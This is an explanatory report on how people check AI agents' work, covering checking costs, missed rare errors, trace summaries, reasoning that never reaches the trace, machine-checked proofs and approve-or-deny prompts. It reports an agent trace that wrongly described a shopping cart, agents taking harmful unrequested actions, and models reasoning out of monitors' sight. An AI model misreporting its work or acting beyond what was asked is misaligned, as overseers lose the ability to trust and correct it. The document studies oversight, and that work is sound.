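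## What does it cost a person to check an AI's output?

Noticing that a draft is wrong takes time and effort. Suppose an agent has written a 100-word email that promises a customer a refund of £180, and an employee has to approve it. Reading the email takes about 25 seconds at 238 words a minute. The employee was busy with something else, so they also have to remember who the customer is and what went wrong. They can't tell from the email whether £180 is the right amount, so they look up the order and the refund policy. Then they decide, return to their earlier work and take a moment to find their place.

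Only the reading time depends directly on the email's length. Finding the evidence can take much longer, and sometimes there is none. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that no reviewer inspects all of a large organisation's code, so the evidence a reviewer needs is missing unless the surrounding system has recorded it.

### When a check is worth making

A check pays when the loss it prevents on average is greater than its cost:

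p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose 5% of the agent's emails contain an error, a check catches 60% of errors, and each error caught saves 40 minutes of apologies and corrections. Each check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 = 1.2 minutes of this work. The employee loses time overall if the check takes two minutes, but saves time if a link to the order cuts it to one minute.

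| Error rate | Value of a check | Net result if it takes 2 minutes | Net result if it takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 minutes | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| 5% | 1.2 minutes | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 1% | 0.24 minutes | −1.76 | −0.76 |

A careful person therefore checks less as the system improves, and this can let more errors through. At a 10% error rate, the employee makes the two-minute check, and 4 wrong emails in 100 reach customers. When the agent improves to 5%, the employee stops checking, and 5 reach customers. The employee loses 40 minutes to the extra error but saves 200 minutes of checking, while the customer who gets the fifth wrong email doesn't benefit from the time saved.

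Whether a check is worth making depends heavily on L, the time lost to a missed error. At a 1% error rate, a one-minute check saves time on average if L is more than 167 minutes, so it is still worth making before a large payment. But people may count only their own losses. If the employee bears a quarter of the 40-minute loss, the one-minute check saves them time only when the error rate is above about 17%.

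People can also choose how thoroughly to check. If a 30-second skim catches 40% of errors, then at a 5% error rate it saves an average of 0.8 minutes, which is more time than it takes. Reading for another 90 seconds raises that to 60% of errors but saves only 0.4 minutes more. Skimming can therefore be sensible, provided the person's estimate of the error rate is right. People also learn that rate by checking, so someone who has stopped may not notice when an update makes the agent worse.

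### How much time people spend on it

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers working on short tasks with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant that suggests code as the user types. Right afterwards, the programmers watched the recordings and labelled what they had been doing. They had spent 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions and 14% writing new code. Activities that existed only because of Copilot, such as waiting for suggestions and editing them, took up 51.5% of their time in total.

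Programmers did much of their checking after accepting a suggestion, so a log of when they press "accept" misses much of this work. Some accepted code before fully verifying it because they wanted to see it with colour highlighting or see what Copilot would add next. They spent an average of 3.3 seconds checking each of these suggestions before accepting it, and 15.2 seconds when later checks are included. Programmers later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

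These proportions may not hold for current agents, which write far more code at a time. Eleven of the 21 programmers had never used Copilot, and nobody did the tasks without it, so the study can't show whether the checking was worth the time.

Newer evidence suggests that checking is still a heavy burden, though it doesn't separately measure the time spent checking. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how research neglects the users of coding agents, reports that agents' code changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions in a standard benchmark. It also cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools. Nearly half did not trust the output, and two-thirds said that half-baked solutions led to more debugging.

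METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on their own projects, with or without AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) reports that AI made them 19% slower, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Liang attributes the delay to the effort of specifying and checking unfamiliar work, but the result covers only total time, not the time spent on those steps. The tools have improved much since then, and a 2026 follow-up became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI. Still, people who misjudge their own time that badly will find it hard to judge whether a check is worth making.

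### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In many experiments, giving people explanations of an AI's answers has failed to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze.

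A simulated AI suggested the right exit from a maze 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The drawn route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. Solving a small maze is about as easy as following a drawn route through it, but in a large maze, following the route saves a long search.

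The form of the explanation also affected overreliance. A route written out as "left, up, right" and so on led to more overreliance than a drawn route, and about as much as no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the formula, the drawn route lowers c and the bonus raises L. Designers who shorten an agent's trace, the record of steps it shows to its user, are also trying to lower c.

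Mazes are close to a best case for checking because every wrong answer came with a route that visibly broke the rules, whereas a language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can take an extremely long time, but checking one only requires looking at each link.

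Most explanations don't settle whether an AI's answer is right. One that does is a highlighted statement in a trusted source that Einstein was born in Ulm, when that is what the AI said. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest, which may say that the film was terrible. When an AI predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation can prove it right, because the outcome isn't known yet. A route drawn through a maze can confirm that the AI chose the right exit, but if the route crosses a wall, the exit may still be right, and the person has to solve the maze to find out.

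Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough to produce it without an explanation. This fits the theory well, but there are only five cases with verification, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed it.

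Software tests are appealing as an explanation of this kind because a computer can run them in seconds. But Wang and colleagues point out that when the same AI writes both the code and the tests, the user has to check whether the tests capture what they wanted.

Overreliance can fall even when checking gets no easier. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced it in two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. A partial explanation leaves the person some of the work, which makes it harder to accept the answer without thinking. But in an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, methods that forced people to think also made them accept fewer correct answers.

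### Why people miss rare errors

The formula treats the catch rate d as fixed, but people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when only 10% of images or fewer contain one.

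Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that the second reading was an experiment, but Evans and colleagues would expect people to try harder when they believe that real patients are at risk.

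People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and they may also become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, based on tests of 60 people. Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of problems as a long session of approving an agent's actions goes on.

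These lapses can affect even someone who intends to check everything. Suppose the agent's error rate on the refund emails fell from 5% to 1%, and the catch rate fell in the same proportion as the radiologists', from 60% to 48%. Missed errors per 1,000 emails would drop from 20 to about 5, compared with 4 if the catch rate had stayed at 60%. That loss is modest, and the effect may be larger or smaller for text or code than for mammograms.

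An AI's answer can also mislead the person checking it. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), pathologists made 920 reviews of tissue slides with AI assistance and missed a diagnosis 35 times. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35 reviews. Those 19 reviews came from six cases, and pathologists had found the cancer in four of the six when they worked without the AI.

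The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed to reduce it, including filming the searchers and using an eye tracker to show them where they had not yet looked. Larger rewards for rare targets help, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

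Planted targets work better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of these Ts, without more false alarms, when the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T more often and gave feedback after each added display. Airports already insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images, mainly to train and monitor staff, and a company could plant errors in an agent's output. However, the benefit in later experiments depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones, so planting errors would mainly help people catch the kinds of errors that someone had thought to plant.

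A second AI can also point out likely errors. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), 800 real reports contained 117 errors, and 56.5% of the model's warnings were correct. Reviewing reports with its help was faster than proofreading without it. But if errors were a tenth as common and the model was just as accurate, only about one warning in ten would be correct. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) notes that such false alarms can create a lot of manual checking.

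### Does checking grow with the size of the task?

An agent that handles a larger task may save the person more work, but it also produces more to check. Liang models a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person's total effort H consists of specifying the novel decisions, checking the output, correcting errors, and dividing the task into pieces the agent can handle.

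H = νE + c_v E + c_c E + c_d E

The constants c_v, c_c and c_d are the average effort per decision for checking, correcting and dividing. Every term contains E, so a task twice as large takes twice the effort. A better agent lowers the constants, but effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

Liang's simulations leave out the cost of dividing the task. They charge one unit of effort to specify a novel decision and two units to correct an error. With 30% novel decisions, a task of 1,000 decisions comes out roughly as follows:

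| Units of effort | Ordinary agent | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 300 | 300 |
| Checking | 50 | 20 |
| Correcting | 490 | 39 |
| Total | 840 | 359 |

The more capable agent cuts the total by more than half, mostly because it makes fewer errors and fixes most of them itself. The simulations can't show that real effort grows in proportion to the task, because Liang built that relationship into the model and acknowledges that the result is essentially bookkeeping. Liang also assumes that the person finds and corrects every remaining error, however rare errors become.

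The model rests on five assumptions:

- **Each decision is independent.** In practice, one instruction such as "use British spelling" can settle hundreds of decisions. Liang accepts that this may greatly reduce the effort of specifying.
- **Each decision is either novel or routine.** Many fall in between, but if each has some chance of needing the person's input, the total still grows with the task.
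- **Checking requires the person to inspect some fixed share of the output.** Automated tests and formal proofs can remove much of this work.
- **The person knows what they want at the start.** In exploratory work, they find out by reacting to results, which takes more effort.
- **The agent doesn't learn during the task.** If it did, and the chance that decision number t was novel fell as 1/t, a task of 1,000 decisions would include about 7 novel ones, and a task of a million about 14.

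A further objection to the assumption about inspection is that people can check a sample. Someone who examines 300 randomly chosen items and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong, whether there are 10,000 items or a million. This assumes they would recognise an error. Sampling estimates the error rate but doesn't show which of the unchecked items are wrong, so it suits product descriptions better than payments.

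Liang also predicts that effort will either grow in proportion to the task or stop growing, with nothing in between. Liang acknowledges that the learning agent in the last assumption is already an exception, so the prediction is only as reliable as the assumptions.

Checking effort that grows with the task may also become small enough not to matter much as agents become more reliable. Liang calculates how many steps an agent can take before the chance of an error-free run falls below 80%. At 95% reliability per step, the person must check after 4 steps. The same formula gives 22 steps at 99% and 223 at 99.9%. The number of checks still doubles when the task doubles, but it falls about tenfold when errors become ten times rarer.

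### When output grows faster than accuracy

Those savings can disappear if people use a better system to produce more. If output rises from 100 items to 300 while the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the number of errors rises from 10 to 15.

If a more accurate AI system is used to produce more outputs, reviewers may have less time to check each one. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the number of undetected errors as Vp(1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p is the error rate, and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If 100 outputs contain 10 errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, 4 get through. If the system becomes twice as accurate but produces 300 outputs, there are 15 errors, and reviewers working the same hours have a third of the time for each output. If their catch rate drops to 30% as a result, 10.5 errors get through.

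Patent offices provide some evidence that less time means worse checking. Naito cites a study of examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The volume of work to check is also rising. Researchers who adopted language models increased their output of scientific preprints by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

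Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays it by 2.6 years. Naito chose that growth rate as an illustration, and no workload can grow that fast forever. The argument also applies only to fields where anyone can submit material, errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check is available, and people remain accountable for mistakes.

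More errors in total don't always make people worse off. Three times as many outputs may be three times as useful, and a person who receives one output is half as likely to get a wrong one. The total matters more when the harm from a single error can outweigh the benefit of many good outputs.

A programmer who can't keep up with the checking can start fewer agents. An institution that accepts work from the public has to limit submissions instead. In 2026, for example, the preprint server arXiv restricted each person to two a month.

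## Can a shorter display make checking faster and more accurate?

Users can keep up with the checking by starting fewer agents or by reading less about each task. Most agents show a full trace, with every step, the reasons for it and a series of screenshots. A designer could replace this with a summary, but that only helps if users can still see the agent's errors.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research program whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. The user can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and chat with the agent. Its trace shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

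### What people missed in the full trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and were free to correct the agent or try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, about half of the final results were wrong:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to an alphabetical list | 5 of 10 |
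| Calculate what a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The errors were small but changed the result. The participant with the wrong pizza order had added garlic puffs and fries. The trace showed all three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In the aquarium task, the agent failed six times to find the youth price, then used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

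The agent had also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The agent seems to have assumed whatever was easiest on each website. The aquarium's site has a box for residents to tick, which the agent consistently left blank. A children's museum's site lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident.

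These results don't show how often the agent would have failed alone, and participants were new to the program. But eight of the 12 said they wanted to leave such an agent running while they did something else. Nine complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Some noticed a warning sign but didn't act on it, including one who saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

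### Three shorter versions

In the second study, participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was right. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the first study. Each participant used three kinds of summary:

- **Flowchart** shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** gives the answer with a short written justification, in which underlined phrases open the relevant screenshots.
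- **Specification** lists the requirements that the answer must meet, with a tick beside each one the agent has met. Below them, it lists the assumptions the agent made, such as that the family will bring no guests to the museum.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Correct judgments when the agent was right | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
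| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The Flowchart, which follows the agent's process most closely, was the worst of the three summaries at exposing errors. Across all three, six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart can show that the agent looked up reviews of six hikes without showing whether it read them correctly. The Specification also showed what the agent could not find, and one participant said the other two summaries concealed this.

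The comparison is rough because each summary came with its own three tasks, so the Specification may have had easier ones. Participants also took about a third longer with the Specification than with the other two summaries, and went back to the full trace more often. They liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those who also ranked the displays for checking put it first.

### More confidence, but no more errors caught

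For the third study, the researchers linked the Specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent lacked the information, or a red cross if the agent had found something that contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

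The researchers compared the displays by Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread of individual results:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4ν − 1))

M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and ν is the number of observations minus 2. The last factor corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the effect. For example, participants who caught an error averaged 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new display. Dividing the 41-second difference by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, which the correction lowers to 0.65. The effect is written as −0.65 because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that a random time with the new display has about a two-in-three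 chance of being shorter than a random time with the ordinary trace.

| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The study had only 12 participants, so its results are uncertain. The confidence interval for time includes zero, so the gain in speed may be due to chance. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. By a standard calculation, a study that measures 12 people under two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. Of these results, only the rise in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does.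 That result rests on 22 judgments, some by the same people, and is one of several comparisons the researchers made. Studies this small are better for finding unexpected problems than for measuring their size.

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new display. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer right answers.

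The ticks may explain why participants felt more confident. The researchers prepared the requirements by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick. Participants also tended to check the parts where right and wrong are clear, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many used the web to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two displays. The researchers did not test whether the added confidence leads to worse decisions, but a person who feels sure of a wrong answer has less reason to check it again.

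### Why summaries hide errors

These studies show a tradeoff between reading time and detail. Suppose a trace has 200 steps of 25 words each. Reading all 5,000 words takes 21 minutes, perhaps longer than doing the task by hand. A 250-word summary takes about a minute to read but has room for only about one word per step.

Suppose in step 140 the agent copied the weekday ticket price instead of the weekend one. The summary reads "Looked up ticket prices on the official website", which is true either way. A sentence that would be the same whether or not the step went wrong provides no information about the error, however clear it is, but it still makes the process look sensible. The agent can't easily fix this by including the important details, because if it had detected the error, it would have corrected the price.

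A list of assumptions partly solves this problem. To list an assumption, the agent only has to know that it could have chosen differently, not that it chose wrongly. "Assumed that you live outside Washington" takes a second or two to read, and the user knows at once whether it is true. Participants in the second study praised these lists, and two used them to find errors. But the list leaves out whatever the agent has overlooked, as with Nivea's sub-brands. Two participants in the third study suspected such omissions when the list was short or empty.

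### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

A full trace can also leave things out, because AI companies often withhold the text in which a model works through a problem. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gave users summaries of this reasoning instead of the original text as of May 2026, and some of Anthropic's strongest models showed none of it by default. Up to 80% of the summaries were missing when the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, according to OpenAI documentation quoted by the technology news site The Stack.

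Models can now also do more without writing down their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate test with a wider range of tasks, puts the figure for GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

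These tests measure what a model can do without written reasoning, not how often agents leave out reasoning in everyday work. But they give reason to trust a check less if it relies on the trace alone. A decision that would take a person half an hour of thought may appear in the trace as a single action with no explanation, and a better summary can't restore reasoning that the agent never wrote.

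Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore call a system verifiable only if people can check its success with "evidence outside the model's own narrative". For the pizza order, that evidence was the shopping cart, where a glance would have revealed the missing item faster than any version of the trace. Such evidence is often harder to get. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 AI systems that carry out scientific research. They found published code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

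### Outputs that carry their own check

The strongest form of compression is an output that comes with a machine-checked proof. It works in three steps:

1. A person or an AI system writes a precise statement in a formal language, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory".
2. The AI writes a proof of the statement, which can be of any length.
3. A small program called a proof checker confirms that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

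When a proof checker verifies the AI's proof, the person has to read only the statement being proved. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense in the proof, because the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. The checker tests the claim independently, unlike a tick in the Magentic-UI display, which only repeated the agent's claim.

A shorter display can save a great deal of reading in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote a proof of it in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean, a widely used language for proofs that a computer can check. A person reading one line per second without a break would need 150 days to read it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent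 Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026, is longer, at about 17 million lines. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran that proof through the checker and had "full confidence" in the result by the next day.

The checker could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. The person must also understand the definitions that the statement uses. Those in Fermat's Last Theorem are familiar from school, but a statement about software may depend on hundreds of definitions that describe the processor and the operating system.

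Until recently, such proofs took too much human labour for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries establish

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes the method. Many libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude turned these tests into formal statements, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other code can call a library, don't lead to a crash under specified conditions. Rocq, an independent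 checker, confirmed the proofs.

A proof covers every input that its statement allows, while a fuzz test tries only some of them. The proofs exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude corrected each bug it found and wrote a new proof for the corrected code. The proofs also apply to the compiled machine code, so a reader doesn't have to trust that the compiler translated the source code correctly.

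But the guarantees are narrow. A proof that an image decoder never crashes doesn't show that it decodes images correctly, since a decoder that returned a black square for every file could also be proven never to crash. The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor (RISC-V), in a mathematical model of Linux. If the model differs from the real system, a program may still fail in a way the proof rules out.

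Errors can also lie in software outside the proof. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests on a compression program with a machine-checked proof. The tests revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run.

Deriving the statements from existing tests spares people from writing each one, but the proofs then cover only what those tests checked for, mainly crashes. An earlier project, Theorem's *lf-lean*, derived its statements from source code instead. AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook's code from one formal language to another without help, and proved that each translation matched the original. Such a proof is very useful for translation, but a perfect translation also reproduces any errors in the original.

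### Proving the wrong statement

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI to write a program that pays refunds, with a proof that no customer gets back more than they paid. The AI expresses this as a statement about every refund r:

amount(r) ≤ price(order(r))

In words, the statement is that no refund is larger than the price of its order. The AI proves the statement and the checker accepts the proof. A customer then returns an order worth £180 and, because of a fault in the program, receives £180 twice. Each payment satisfies the statement, but the customer has received £360. The proof is valid, but the statement limits only each payment, and the owner meant to limit the total refunded for each order.

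The owner can repair the statement, but each version allows some other behaviour that the owner doesn't want:

| Proved statement | What the program may still do |
|---|---|
| No single refund exceeds the price of the order | Refund the same £180 order twice |
| All refunds for an order add up to no more than its price | Never pay a refund |
| All refunds for a returned order add up to exactly its price, and other orders get none | Pay the money into the wrong account |

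The last statement may also be too strict. If the owner sometimes refunds £20 to a customer who keeps a scratched table, a program that satisfies the statement can't issue that refund.

Checking now takes much less reading, because the owner reads one line instead of the whole program. But the owner has to read that line more carefully than any line of an ordinary trace. An AI could translate it into plain English, but "customers never get back more than they paid" sounds like a fair translation of both the first and the second statement, so the translation would be another summary that hides the error.

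Finding the right statement can be a large part of the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. The model found all 21 by writing informal proofs when the researchers gave it the rules, but it found only eight when it had to work out the rules from the code. The researchers could supply the right rules because they already knew about the bugs, an advantage that someone specifying a new program doesn't have. Metz likewise notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

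A specification can also become too long to read. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof that the encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches its specification. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the specification and the reasoning about it took about 1.2 million lines of Lean, and the proof that the compiled program follows the specification took another 5.3 million. The AI agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review, which greatly reduces the reading but leaves reviewers dependent on the agents having flagged the right parts.

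Someone also has to check that the statement describes the program in use. FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a given reply, exists as a paper, a set of Lean statements and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve's developers don't promise that all three match. A person has to read the Lean statements to check, and the developers provide an interactive diagram to help.

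Examples may be easier to judge than formulas. Before proving anything, the AI could search for surprising cases that the statement allows and show them to the shop owner one at a time: "An order for £180 receives two refunds of £180. Is that allowed?" The owner needs no training in logic to answer no, and that one-bit answer is enough to reject the first statement. The method reveals only the problems that the AI's search finds, so the owner would still have to think about cases the AI doesn't show.

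## How reliable are approve-or-deny prompts?

The shop owner answers a one-bit question about a case the AI picked because it was surprising. A programmer working with a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of one-bit questions a day, mostly about routine commands. Each is an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it.

In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the process works like this:

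1. The agent chooses an action, such as a command that deletes old files, and the program pauses.
2. The user reads the command and allows or denies it. They can also tell the program not to ask again about similar commands.
3. If the user allows the command, the program runs it and the agent continues from the result. Otherwise the agent has to find another way or ask for guidance.

The prompts cover risks that a review of the finished code can miss, because a command can delete a database or send a password to a stranger without leaving any trace in the code.

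### What people approve

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they checked it and found a problem.

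Other figures from Anthropic suggest that many users want the prompts to stop. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with no prompts.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to prompts after answering many of them. Developers describe it in the interviews and survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Of 107 survey respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

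Even people who check code carefully may not check actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew about the risks didn't report more care either. Of those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice, 70% often did this, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. These are developers' own reports of what they do "often", so they are better for comparing groups than for estimating how many commands go unread.

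### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic measured the reliability of approve-or-deny prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

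143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The share of testers who blocked the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The published counts also show how much the two checks overlapped:

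| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding their check to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The experiment has several limits. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no project or data of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers blocked, even though someone who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also sells the product that did better.

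Above all, the experiment compares the classifier with typical clicking, not with careful review. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

Evidence from real sessions is consistent with the experiment, but less clear. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

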